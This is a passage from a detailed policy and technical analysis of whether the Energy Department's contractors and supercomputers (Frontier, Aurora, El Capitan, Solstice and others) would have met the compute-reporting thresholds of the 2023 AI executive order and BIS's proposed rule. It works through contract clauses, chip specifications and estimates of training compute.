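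### What a contract lets the contractor disclose

Contractors could not have used their agreements with the Energy Department to avoid a valid BIS survey. *970.5204-2 Laws, regulations, and DOE directives* (2000), another of the department's standard clauses, requires the contractor to comply with applicable federal regulations unless the "appropriate regulatory agency" grants relief in writing. For a BIS survey, that agency would be BIS, so the Energy Department could not have excused the contractor on its own.

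The Berkeley Lab contract is consistent with this. It lets the laboratory's director propose alternatives to some of the department's internal requirements, but the procedure doesn't affect federal laws and regulations. The parties also promise to cooperate with any law that puts the laboratory under outside regulators. The contract's examples are nuclear, workplace and environmental regulators, so the promise adds little to the case for reporting to BIS. A duty to follow "applicable" regulations also doesn't show that any particular one applies.

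The confidentiality clause in the Oak Ridge contract is a more serious obstacle, though a limited one. UT-Battelle may not give third parties confidential information that belongs to the government or to other companies unless the contracting officer authorises it in writing. The clause covers information that UT-Battelle receives to do its work. It exempts anything in the public domain, so it would not prevent UT-Battelle from reporting the location and speed of a supercomputer that the laboratory had already announced. It could prevent UT-Battelle from describing a model that a visiting company was training in confidence, but that company would be the developer and could report the model itself.

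The contract also requires UT-Battelle to show the department drafts of reports to regulators early enough for a substantive review. The review would have delayed a report without blocking it, but it would have fit awkwardly with the deadlines in the proposed rule. Respondents would have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions and seven days to answer follow-ups, though they could have asked for more time on the follow-ups.

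A contractor's best objection to reporting is that the government already has the information. *970.5204-3 Access to and ownership of records* (2024) gives the government ownership of nearly all records that a contractor creates or acquires in doing its work. The exceptions include personnel files, legal advice, confidential company finances and some records of licensing and joint research, but the government may inspect and copy even those. The earlier version of the clause, *970.5204-3 Access to and ownership of records* (2014), also contained the ownership rule. Under that rule, training logs and safety-test results from the contractor's own projects would normally belong to the government.

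The Energy Department could therefore have collected most of what BIS wanted and passed it on without using the DPA. UT-Battelle could reasonably have cited the rule in section 705 against demanding data that a federal agency already has, and told BIS to ask the department first. BIS would have answered that records in a laboratory's filing system are not available to it until someone hands them over. That reply would be fair only if BIS had asked the department and been refused.

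BIS could also have enforced a survey much more easily against a contractor than against a department, because BIS and the contractor would have been separate parties in court. According to section 705 on FindLaw, the court can punish as contempt any refusal to obey its order to testify or produce documents.

### Classified machines

The proposed rule, like the cluster clause, has no exemption for classified work. It also has none for government contractors. Read literally, it would have required a private company that ran a large enough secret cluster for an intelligence agency to report it.

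The proposed procedure could not have handled a report containing classified information. The proposal had respondents notify BIS by email each quarter and did not mention a separate channel for classified material. BIS promised to keep submissions confidential under the DPA, but that protection is designed for business secrets and restricts what the government may publish. Classification rules restrict who may see the information, even within the government, and require secure systems for sending and storing it.

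Classification did not necessarily rule out reporting. Cleared officials who need the information can receive secrets from another agency, so the Commerce Department could have arranged for a few cleared staff to receive these reports securely. Until it did, a contractor that emailed BIS the location of a classified computer could have committed a crime. A sensible lawyer would have advised the company not to report and to refer the matter to the agency that owned the secret.

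At the weapons laboratories, secrecy is less of an obstacle to reporting computers than to reporting models. The Energy Department announces many of its large supercomputers, including ones that run classified simulations of nuclear weapons. The cluster clause covered only a cluster's existence, location and total computing power. For an announced machine, the first two are usually public and the third often is. The model clause required much more, including test results and the security measures around the weights. Much of that could be secret for a model trained on weapons data, even if the computer itself was public knowledge.

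### Shared models and their weights

The texts are least clear when several bodies build a model together. Suppose UT-Battelle's scientists and two universities train a model on a government machine. Each of them develops it in some sense, but neither the order nor the proposal states whether all three must report or one can report for the group. This would be a minor inconvenience in an ordinary industry survey, but the AI reports also covered security measures and red-team results, and each partner might know only part of the answer.

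Companies also had to report who owned the weights, which would have been another difficulty. The standard property clause doesn't settle the question, because its rule on title covers tangible things such as materials and equipment, and weights are numbers in a file. If the weights count as records that the contractor generated, they belong to the government. But the records clause also recognises that contractors may hold copyrights and patents in work done at the laboratory, and a visiting university may have rights under its own agreement. UT-Battelle would have known who possessed the weights on its disks, but it might have needed the Energy Department's lawyers to determine who owned them.

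## Machine specifications: Energy Department supercomputers and the cluster threshold

None of the Energy Department's supercomputers clearly reached the cluster threshold while the order was in force. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, was far below it. In 8-bit arithmetic, El Capitan, at Livermore, came within about 10 per cent of the threshold, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, was so close that some public specifications put it above and others below. The first government machine that would plainly exceed the threshold is Solstice, which Nvidia announced for Argonne nine months after Trump revoked the order.

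### The order's test and the proposed one

The White House set three conditions for a reportable cluster. Its machines had to be in a single datacenter. A network of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) had to connect them "transitively", so two machines counted as connected if a chain of others linked them. Together they had to have a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

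The proposed rule in the Federal Register changed all three conditions, as well as the event that would trigger a report:

| | The order (October 2023) | The proposed rule (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A single datacenter | No condition |
| Network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum | 10^20 operations per second for training AI | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
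| Trigger | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" a cluster |

BIS did not explain these changes.

Sparsity means that some of a model's weights are exactly zero. Many chips can exploit a fixed pattern called 2:4 structured sparsity, in which two of every four weights are zero, by skipping the multiplications by zero and finishing in half the time. Manufacturers then advertise double the speed, counting the skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them. AMD (2024) lists sparsity as an additional doubling of performance in a presentation on its MI300X chip. A peak performance figure that excludes this doubling is called a dense peak. Training runs mostly use dense arithmetic, since developers don't know which weights they can safely set to zero until the model is partly trained.

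The order doesn't mention sparsity, and this could have mattered for El Capitan. AMD rates that machine's MI300A chip at 1,961 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 3,922 trillion with sparsity. The total for the whole machine is 9.0 × 10^19 without sparsity and 1.8 × 10^20 with it. An owner who took "theoretical maximum" to mean the largest number on the specification sheet would have concluded that El Capitan was reportable.

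The dense figure still fits the order's wording better, because the order defines a floating-point operation as a "mathematical operation or assignment" and a multiplication that the chip skips is neither. BIS's phrase "without sparsity" therefore probably clarified the test and did not loosen it.

### Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan

Each of these machines consists of thousands of nodes, which are computers with several AI chips each. A machine's theoretical maximum computing capacity is its number of chips multiplied by the dense peak of each chip.

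Frontier is the simplest case. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide*, it has 9,856 nodes with four AMD MI250X chips each, or 39,424 chips. AMD rates the MI250X at 383 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and gives the same figure for 8-bit and 4-bit integers:

39,424 × 383 × 10^12 ≈ 1.5 × 10^19 operations per second.

Frontier therefore had 15 per cent of the capacity needed to meet the threshold, and no other number format would have raised that share. The facility's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* gives a lower count of about 9,400 nodes, which reduces the total to 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second.

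Aurora has 63,744 Intel Data Center GPU Max chips, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora Machine Overview*. Intel rates each chip at 839 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,678 trillion in 8-bit integer arithmetic, according to HotHardware's *Intel Unveils Xeon CPU Max And Data Center GPU Max*. Multiplying these ratings by the number of chips gives 5.3 × 10^19 and 1.07 × 10^20 operations per second, so Aurora exceeded the threshold by 7 per cent on the 8-bit rating.

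But Intel's ratings assume a chip with every circuit switched on. Intel lists 8,192 eight-bit operations per clock tick, evidently for one core. *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025) gives 128 cores per chip and up to 1.6 billion ticks per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives the 1,678 trillion operations per second.

Argonne's overview shows that only 448 of the 512 matrix engines, the circuits that do this arithmetic, are active in each half of an Aurora chip. Makers of large chips often disable some circuits so that they can use chips with small defects. With an eighth of the engines off, Aurora's totals fall to 4.7 × 10^19 in 16-bit arithmetic and 9.4 × 10^19 in 8-bit, which is 6 per cent below the threshold.

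Aurora's 21,248 CPUs narrow the gap slightly. They would add 1.4 × 10^18 operations per second at the 8-bit speed that Allen and colleagues measured, and somewhat more at their theoretical peak. A lawyer advising Argonne would have needed the exact specification of the chips Intel delivered.

The measured speed of the AI chips was much lower than either theoretical figure. Allen and colleagues found a median of 854 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half of Intel's rating. A test of theoretical capacity does not take measured speed into account. In *Single node "GPU-Peak" benchmarks*, Argonne's staff declined to compare their measurements with theoretical values, which they called "full of assumptions".

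Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists 46,080 MI300A chips for El Capitan. AMD's dense ratings per chip are 981 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,961 trillion in 8-bit, so the machine's totals are 4.5 × 10^19 and 9.0 × 10^19. The laboratory's *Reference Systems* gives a lower count of 44,544 chips, as does *El Capitan*, a page of technical notes on the machine at its debut in November 2024. That count reduces the 8-bit total to 8.7 × 10^19.

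The discrepancy is bigger for the 16-bit figure. The laboratory's own total is 1.8 × 10^19, only 40 per cent of what AMD's rating implies, and the reason is unclear. This doesn't affect the result, since El Capitan's dense peak is below the threshold on all these counts, but it shows how much a report could have depended on whose number the operator used.

| Machine | AI chips | Dense 16-bit peak (per second) | Dense 8-bit peak (per second) |
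|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 39,424 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^19 |
| Aurora, all engines | 63,744 | 5.3 × 10^19 | 1.07 × 10^20 |
| Aurora, active engines only | 63,744 | 4.7 × 10^19 | 9.4 × 10^19 |
| El Capitan | 46,080 | 4.5 × 10^19 | 9.0 × 10^19 |

### Whether 8-bit integer speed is capacity "for training AI"

Aurora's capacity in 16-bit arithmetic was about half the threshold. It was a borderline case only if its 8-bit integer speed counted as capacity "for training AI".

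The order's text gives some support for counting integer speed. It mentions integer operations, which the drafters would have had no reason to include if integer speed never counted. It also uses a theoretical maximum and specifies no number format.

But "for training AI" must also exclude some number formats. Otherwise an owner would have to calculate a cluster's capacity using the fastest format its chips support, even if that format were useless for training. Allen and colleagues list 4-bit integers, which have only 16 possible values, among the formats Aurora's chips support.

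Integers are poorly suited to training, which makes a long series of very small adjustments to a model's weights. The 256 values of an 8-bit integer are evenly spaced, so any adjustment much smaller than the spacing rounds to zero. A floating-point number's exponent lets the same few bits represent both tiny and large values. Developers therefore use 8-bit integers mainly to run finished models.

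Even in a 16-bit format, some models fail to learn on Frontier, because its chips round the very smallest numbers in the older FP16 format to zero. The *Frontier User Guide* therefore recommends bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a wider range of magnitudes.

Eight-bit floating point (FP8) is more useful for training than 8-bit integers. By the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model largely in FP8, which was strong evidence that the format was suitable for training. AMD gives the MI300A the same peak in FP8 as in 8-bit integers, so El Capitan's 9.0 × 10^19 operations per second is capacity it could use for training. Aurora's chips do not support FP8.

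The better reading is that an operator should use the fastest format in which people actually train models. On that reading, El Capitan was closest to the threshold, at 90 per cent, and Aurora was at about 50 per cent. The word "integer" keeps a purpose because it covers a developer who manages to train in integers. A cautious operator at Argonne would still have asked BIS, especially as a cluster report required so little information.

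A stranger argument relies on the word "assignment" in the order's definition. The basic step of AI arithmetic is D = A × B + C, which is usually counted as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Read literally, the definition would count assigning the result to D as a third. That would raise every figure in the table by half and put both Aurora and El Capitan over the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic. Nobody rates chips this way, and the BIS proposal would have ruled it out.

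### Network links and separate clusters

All three machines easily passed the order's network test. They use Hewlett Packard Enterprise's (HPE) Slingshot network, in which each link runs at 200 Gbit/s. Frontier and El Capitan have four links per node, which gives 800 Gbit/s per node. Aurora has eight, which gives 1,600 Gbit/s.

The proposed minimum of 300 Gbit/s is harder to apply because BIS did not specify whether to measure a single link or add up all the links of a node. If BIS meant a single link, the three machines' 200 Gbit/s links would have fallen below the minimum, and nobody would have had to report the machines, regardless of their computing speed. Nvidia's large clusters from the same period commonly used 400 Gbit/s links and would have remained covered. This seemingly technical update could therefore have exempted the government's three largest known machines while still covering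 the newest commercial ones.

Adding the links together makes more sense for a rule about training, because a large job can use all of a node's links at once. But engineers usually describe a network by the speed of one link, and "networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" could easily refer to that speed. BIS would have had to choose between these readings before anyone could apply the rule to a Slingshot machine.

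The proposal also dropped the single-datacenter condition, which would have brought in companies that connect several buildings for one training run. Among government sites, Livermore is the interesting case. Besides El Capitan, the laboratory has two smaller machines with the same chips, Tuolumne with 4,608 and rzAdams with 512. The three have 51,200 chips in total:

51,200 × 1,961.2 × 10^12 ≈ 1.004 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic.

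Livermore's combined hardware thus exceeded the threshold by less than half a per cent. The laboratory almost certainly did not have a reportable cluster, however, because both versions of the test required the machines to share a fast network. El Capitan is in the laboratory's Secure Computing Facility, and the other two machines are in separate computing zones. If FP8 counted, the same chips on one network would have been reportable.

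### Machines already in place

The proposed rule's phrase "coming into possession" might have exempted older machines, so whether an operator had to report could have depended on when each machine arrived.

Frontier dates from 2022. TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists Aurora as installed in 2023, and Livermore commissioned El Capitan in 2024. BIS accepted comments on its proposed rule until 11 October 2024, so all three machines would probably have been in place before a final rule could take effect. Read literally, the proposal would not have required a report on any of them unless the operator expanded the machine, but BIS probably did not intend that reading.

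It can be hard to date possession of a supercomputer such as Aurora. Intel's hardware was at Argonne in 2023, but Allen and colleagues write that Aurora opened to general users and began its first production science runs in the first quarter of 2025. Possession might begin with delivery, formal acceptance, or regular use, and under a quarterly reporting rule those dates fall in different reports.

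### Machines announced since 2025

In October 2025 Nvidia announced two machines for Argonne: Equinox, with 10,000 of its Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. It advertised 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" for the pair. An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second, so that figure appears to be 22 times the threshold.

The advertised figure needs converting first. Dividing it among 110,000 chips gives 20 × 10^15 operations per second each, which is Nvidia's rating for Blackwell in 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. The conversion goes as follows:

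- Without sparsity: 2,200 ÷ 2 = 1,100 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic.
- In 8-bit arithmetic: 1,100 ÷ 2 = 550 exaflops.
- In 16-bit arithmetic: 550 ÷ 2 = 275 exaflops.

Solstice accounts for ten elevenths of this total, or about 5.0 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and 2.5 × 10^20 in 16-bit. It would exceed the order's threshold in any format that developers normally use for training, regardless of how integer operations and sparsity are treated. Equinox has a tenth as many chips and would remain below the threshold, at 5.0 × 10^19 in 8-bit arithmetic and 2.5 × 10^19 in 16-bit.

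Nvidia expected Equinox in the first half of 2026, but it may have been late. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, describes Lux, at Oak Ridge, as the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission to go live, in November 2026. The Genesis Mission is a government AI programme that was eight months old in July 2026 (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). If Equinox and Solstice belong to the programme, Amir's description implies that neither was running when Lux went live.

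Lux is the first of two machines that AMD is developing for the Energy Department in a $1 billion deal, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). It uses AMD's MI355X chips and entered the TOP500 ranking in November 2026 at number 14. This ranking is enough to estimate whether Lux reaches the threshold without a chip count.

The MI350X is a close relative of Lux's chip. AMD rates it at about 4.6 × 10^15 dense 8-bit operations per second, so a machine would need about 21,700 of them to reach the 10^20 threshold. At 72.1 trillion 64-bit operations per second each, those chips would have a combined 64-bit peak of 1.6 × 10^18. TOP500 ranks machines by a 64-bit benchmark, and Aurora ranked third in November 2024 with a peak of 2.0 × 10^18. A Lux large enough to exceed the threshold should therefore have ranked near the top. It ranked 14th, so it is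 very probably well below the threshold, unless the benchmark ran on only a small part of the machine.

The second AMD machine, Discovery, is due at Oak Ridge in 2028. Doudna, at Berkeley Lab, is to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and Nvidia and the Energy Department planned it for late 2026. Los Alamos is to get two machines, Mission and Vision, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). HPE will build both, also with Vera Rubin chips. Los Alamos intends Mission for classified weapons work and Vision for open science.

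| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Status in late 2026 | Against the 10^20 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Due in early 2026, apparently late | Below in 16-bit and 8-bit |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Announced, apparently not running | Above in 16-bit and 8-bit |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | Running | Very probably below |
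| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD | Due in 2028 | Unknown |
| Doudna | Berkeley Lab | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Planned for late 2026 | Unknown |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Planned | Unknown |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Planned | Unknown |

Once the number of chips in each machine is known, the four unknowns could be resolved with simple arithmetic, using the manufacturer's dense 8-bit and 16-bit ratings.

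The number of chips needed to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second has fallen quickly, from about 261,000 of Frontier's to 51,000 of El Capitan's in 8-bit arithmetic. This is partly because manufacturers now design chips mainly for AI. AMD's MI350X, for example, is slower than the MI300A at 64-bit matrix arithmetic (72.1 trillion operations per second against 122.6 trillion) but more than twice as fast at 16-bit. A laboratory that replaces an old supercomputer with one of similar size will therefore come much closer to the threshold, even if it never decides to build an AI machine.

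### Government and private machines

Government machines led the TOP500 ranking while the order was in force, but the ranking measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, and many commercial AI clusters are never entered. By late 2024, the largest private machine was already faster than the government machines in the number formats used for AI training.

That was Colossus, in Memphis, which Elon Musk's xAI brought into service that year with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. Nvidia rates the H100, the standard Hopper chip, at about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second and twice that in 8-bit. Colossus could therefore perform about 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit and 2.0 × 10^20 in 8-bit, roughly twice the capacity of Aurora or El Capitan and, in 16-bit, more than six times that of Frontier.

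So even the best-known private cluster fell slightly short of the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. This may help explain why BIS, in September 2024, put the number of companies above its thresholds at "between zero and 15", a range that suggests BIS was itself unsure which companies, if any, exceeded them. The government's machines were slightly behind those of the companies BIS had in mind.

Solstice would have two and a half times the 16-bit capacity that Colossus had with its first 100,000 chips, which would make it a large machine by 2024 standards. It would be less exceptional by the time it runs, because private clusters have grown too. xAI was doubling Colossus by the end of 2024, and Morgan (2026), in *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*, describes Microsoft turning to AMD for large clusters of its own.

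### How the laboratories use the machines

A machine's theoretical peak performance is the same whether it trains a large AI model or runs a physics simulation. Livermore designed El Capitan for large-scale simulation, and it is a main platform for the Energy Department's nuclear weapons simulation programme. Oak Ridge built Frontier for modelling, simulation and AI.

Allen and colleagues list 34 first-year projects on Aurora from INCITE, a competitive programme that gives researchers time on the department's supercomputers. Ten of them use AI software, including AuroraGPT, a project to train language models for science. Most of the others are simulations, on subjects such as black holes, fusion reactors and the climate. Fewer than ten may involve training AI, since one of the ten, CertRandomness, appears from its name to be about generating certified random numbers.

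A supercomputer can also run AI jobs across the whole machine without training a single large model. Aurora's staff ran an image-recognition benchmark, ResNet-50, on 9,918 nodes as about 58 separate training jobs, running side by side on 171 nodes each. In another test, for cancer research software, they ran 48 copies of the program on every node. We can't infer from either test how long Aurora would take to train a model near the 10^26 threshold, or whether anyone ever tried.

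## Training records: government runs and the 10^26 and 10^23 thresholds

Public records show no sign that anyone trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on an Energy Department machine while the order was in force. Frontier could have reached 10^26 in about seven months of uninterrupted work, but many projects share it, and published training runs on the department's machines are thousands of times smaller than that. Frontier could cross the lower threshold of 10^23, which applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, in a few hours.

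### How long each machine would need

The time a machine needs to reach a threshold depends on its theoretical peak and its utilisation:

time = threshold ÷ (theoretical peak × utilisation)

For Frontier, at 35 per cent utilisation, this gives

10^26 ÷ (1.51 × 10^19 × 0.35) ≈ 1.9 × 10^7 seconds, or 219 days.

The lower of the two published node counts gives 230 days. The table shows the same calculation for the other machines, using their peak dense 16-bit performance.

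| Machine | Peak (operations per second) | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 1.51 × 10^19 | 219 days | 5.3 hours |
| El Capitan | 4.52 × 10^19 | 73 days | 1.8 hours |
| Aurora, higher peak | 4.68 × 10^19 | 71 days | 1.7 hours |
| Aurora, lower peak | 2.92 × 10^19 | 113 days | 2.7 hours |
| Solstice (planned) | 2.25 × 10^20 | 15 days | 21 minutes |

El Capitan would need only 37 days in 8-bit floating point, but 184 days in 16-bit if Livermore's own, much lower 16-bit total is right.

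Aurora has two rows because published figures for its peak performance differ. The higher one is Intel's rating, reduced to exclude the matrix engines that are switched off. *AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather model trained on Aurora, gives a peak of 458 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each chip. That is almost exactly what the active engines would reach at one billion clock ticks per second, while the higher figure assumes 1.6 billion. The lower clock speed may be closer to what the chips sustain under load, but a theoretical peak would normally use the maximum.

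The Solstice row uses a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second for Nvidia's B200 chip. This figure comes from *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting existing AI models for national use. Nvidia's advertised total for Solstice implies a slightly faster chip, and at that speed the time would be 13 days.

Thirty-five per cent of peak is a reasonable assumption. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023), an Oak Ridge team reached 38 per cent with a model of 22 billion parameters, 36 per cent with 175 billion and 32 per cent with a trillion. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports about 40 per cent on Frontier and at least 50 per cent on Perlmutter, an older Nvidia machine at Berkeley Lab.

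Frontier does worse partly because its chips fall well short of their advertised speed. Each chip consists of two halves that software treats as separate processors. AMD advertises 192 trillion operations per second for each half, but *Democratizing AI* measured at most 125 trillion, or 65 per cent. Even if a training run matched that speed on the whole machine, it would need about 118 days. A real run would take much longer, especially since the 40 per cent figure comes from runs on at most 4,096 of Frontier's 78,848 chip halves, and chips usually spend more time waiting for one another as a job grows.

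These calculations also assume that one team has the entire machine. A company can reserve a cluster for one model for months, but the Energy Department divides time on its open supercomputers among competing projects. If Aurora's 34 first-year INCITE projects equally split a full year on the whole machine, with no time lost to maintenance or other users, each would get less than 11 days, enough for roughly 10^25 operations. A project would need seven to eleven such shares to reach 10^26.

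Of the three machines, only Frontier was in regular use for all 448 days the order was in force. A training run above 10^26 operations would have taken about half of that time and displaced nearly every other user. Oak Ridge probably could not have done this unnoticed on an open scientific machine.

### The biological threshold

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so a laboratory could reach it with part of its machine. A team using one per cent of Frontier, about 99 nodes, would reach 10^23 operations in 22 days.

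Much smaller government machines could also reach the 10^23 threshold. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department. According to *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the laboratory's TX-GAIN cluster has 316 nodes with two Nvidia H100 chips each, and ranked 114th in the world in June 2025. At the standard H100's rating and 35 per cent utilisation, the cluster could do that many operations in less than a week.

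A simple rule converts the threshold into a size of model. For each unit of training data (a token, which in text is a word or part of one), a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. Total training compute is therefore roughly

6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with 10 billion parameters would cross the threshold of 10^23 operations after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens of DNA or protein sequence, and a model with 40 billion parameters would cross it after about 420 billion tokens.

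Even in 2024, 10^23 operations was not much for a general AI model. That April, Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, listed 81 models above that level. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number at 324 or more about a year later. Most of these are general models, so the biological threshold does not apply to them.

The 10^23 threshold for biology models was therefore the one a laboratory was most likely to meet. The national laboratories also routinely work on biology, and they have many scientific reasons to model proteins and genomes but no commercial reason to build a very large chatbot. It isn't clear whether any of them crossed 10^23. In mid-2025 Epoch AI found no publicly disclosed biology model above 10^25, but that doesn't rule out laboratory models between 10^23 and 10^25. Epoch AI also keeps a database of biology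 models with estimates of training compute, which would be the natural place to start looking.

A laboratory near the 10^23 threshold would also have had to decide what "primarily" biological data meant, because scientific models often combine sequences with research papers. A run of 2 × 10^23 operations would be above that threshold if 60 per cent of the tokens were protein sequences. If only 40 per cent were, the 10^26 threshold would apply instead, and the run would be about 500 times below it.

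Under the rule that BIS proposed, a laboratory that trained a protein model with 10^24 operations would have had nothing to report, although the training used ten times the order's 10^23 threshold for biological models. The operative text of the proposal includes only the 10^26 threshold. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it would deal with biological models in "a separate survey", but it gave no date and did not name the recipients.

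This also affects how much weight to give BIS's estimate that no more than 15 companies, all of them technology firms, exceeded the thresholds. The proposal covered only the higher threshold for models, so BIS probably did not count developers of biological models, the group most likely to include a national laboratory.

### Documented runs on government machines

The best-known early example is the Oak Ridge study of 2023, which trained a model with a trillion parameters on Frontier. That sounds enormous for the time, but the team ran the training for only ten iterations, to measure its speed. An iteration is one adjustment of the model's parameters after it has processed a batch of data. Even with a generous 20 million tokens in each batch, the total would be

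6 × 10^12 × (10 × 2 × 10^7) = 1.2 × 10^21 operations,

which is about 80,000 times below 10^26. To reach the threshold, the same model would have had to process nearly 17 trillion tokens. At the speed the team measured, that would have taken the whole of Frontier 240 days.

The following year, *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) described MatGPT, a family of language models for materials science. One version had 1.7 billion parameters. Small scientific models like this are far below the 10^26 threshold, however much data a laboratory collects. This one would need almost 10 quadrillion tokens to reach it, several hundred times as much text as companies were using for their largest models.

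Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) describe a more substantial set of runs in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*. They trained five models, called Mula, on Aurora. One is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The other four are mixtures of experts, which are divided into many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token, so the estimate for these models counts only the active parameters.

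The two longest runs used 4 trillion tokens each. Both models have 1.3 billion active parameters, although one has 6.9 billion in total, so each took about

6 × 1.3 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^12 ≈ 3.1 × 10^22 operations.

The team used 1,536 chips for each of these runs, or 2.4 per cent of Aurora's chips. The three larger models had up to 220 billion parameters, but the team stopped training them at 100 billion tokens because it aimed to show that its software could handle models of that size.

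| Model | Machine | Parameters (active) | Tokens | AI chips | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge trillion-parameter test | Frontier | 1 trillion (all) | Ten iterations | At least 256 | About 10^21 |
| Mula-1B | Aurora | 1.3 billion (all) | 4 trillion | 1,536 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Mula-7B-A1B | Aurora | 6.9 billion (1.3 billion) | 4 trillion | 1,536 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Mula-20B-A2B | Aurora | 20 billion (2.4 billion) | 100 billion | 1,536 | 1.4 × 10^21 |
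| Mula-100B-A7B | Aurora | 100 billion (7.6 billion) | 100 billion | 1,536 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| Mula-220B-A10B | Aurora | 220 billion (10 billion) | 100 billion | 1,536 | 6.0 × 10^21 |

The longest Mula runs used about 1/3,200 of the 10^26 threshold. That is still nearly a third of the 10^23 operations that the biological threshold allows, and the runs used only a small part of one machine. If the data had been DNA, a model about three times the size would have been just under the biological threshold.

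Vooturi and colleagues also ran the largest Mula model on up to 6,144 chips, almost a tenth of Aurora, and kept about 90 per cent scaling efficiency. Scaling efficiency compares the speed per chip in a large job with the speed per chip in a small one, so unlike utilisation, it can be high even when every chip is idle half the time. The result still suggests that a team could spread a much larger run across Aurora without losing much speed.

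The Mula runs also show that models trained with the same amount of compute can differ widely in ability. The two models trained on 4 trillion tokens took the same number of operations, so a threshold based on operations would not distinguish between them. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, one scored 47 per cent and the other 26 per cent, about what guessing would give.

It is also doubtful that these count as government models. Vooturi and colleagues work for Intel at a laboratory in India, so under the order the developer would have been Intel, not Argonne, which runs the machine. Under the proposed rule, Intel's foreign branches would have counted as part of a covered U.S. person, but a separately incorporated Indian subsidiary might not have.

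Argonne's own AuroraGPT project is harder to compare with the thresholds because no published paper appears to give enough detail to estimate the compute of a training run. The project's share of Aurora makes a run above 10^26 operations very unlikely, but is easily enough for one above 10^23.

Lincoln Laboratory's published run is smaller still. Its researchers used 256 of TX-GAIN's chips to train a 350-million-parameter model on compiled software code. The subject is of some interest because the order was concerned with AI that finds software flaws, but a model that small would need to train on about 48 quadrillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

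A public institution can train on a much larger scale. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens at the country's national supercomputing centre with an estimated 6.74 × 10^24 operations. The simple rule gives a similar figure of 6.3 × 10^24. The run took about 6 million chip-hours, which implies a utilisation of about 32 per cent if the chips have the same 16-bit peak as an H100. Frontier could have done the same work in 15 days.

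Apertus used more than 200 times as many operations as the longest Mula runs, so the gap between those published runs and 10^26 is mostly due to the laboratories' priorities. But even Apertus, a national project with a large machine and several months available, was still 15 times below the threshold.

### Company models above 10^26

Companies had barely crossed the 10^26 threshold themselves when Trump revoked the order. In September 2024, BIS wrote that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing an April 2024 study by Epoch AI. The first model Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after the revocation.

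xAI almost certainly began training Grok-3 while the order was in force, however. Epoch AI's estimate for the model is 4.6 × 10^26 operations. With 200,000 Hopper chips, twice the number with which Colossus started, a run of that size would take about 77 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation. Since the order covered models that a company was still developing, the date of release would not have mattered.

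Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25, but only two have an estimate above 10^26. One is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative and that could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Several other models on the list have no numerical estimate. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's scores on standard tests, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

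No later public count of models above 10^26 seems to be available. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected from past trends that there would be about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment, but this forecast is not a count of existing models. Epoch AI's data overview, apparently updated in or after July 2026, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Newer models may well have used more, but leading developers rarely disclose the figure.

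Training Grok 4 took about 16,000 times as many operations as the longest Mula runs. The hardware gap is much smaller, since Colossus opened with only about twice El Capitan's peak 16-bit speed. Most of the difference comes from xAI using a large share of its machine for months on one model, which no laboratory is known to have done.

### Fine-tuning a company's model

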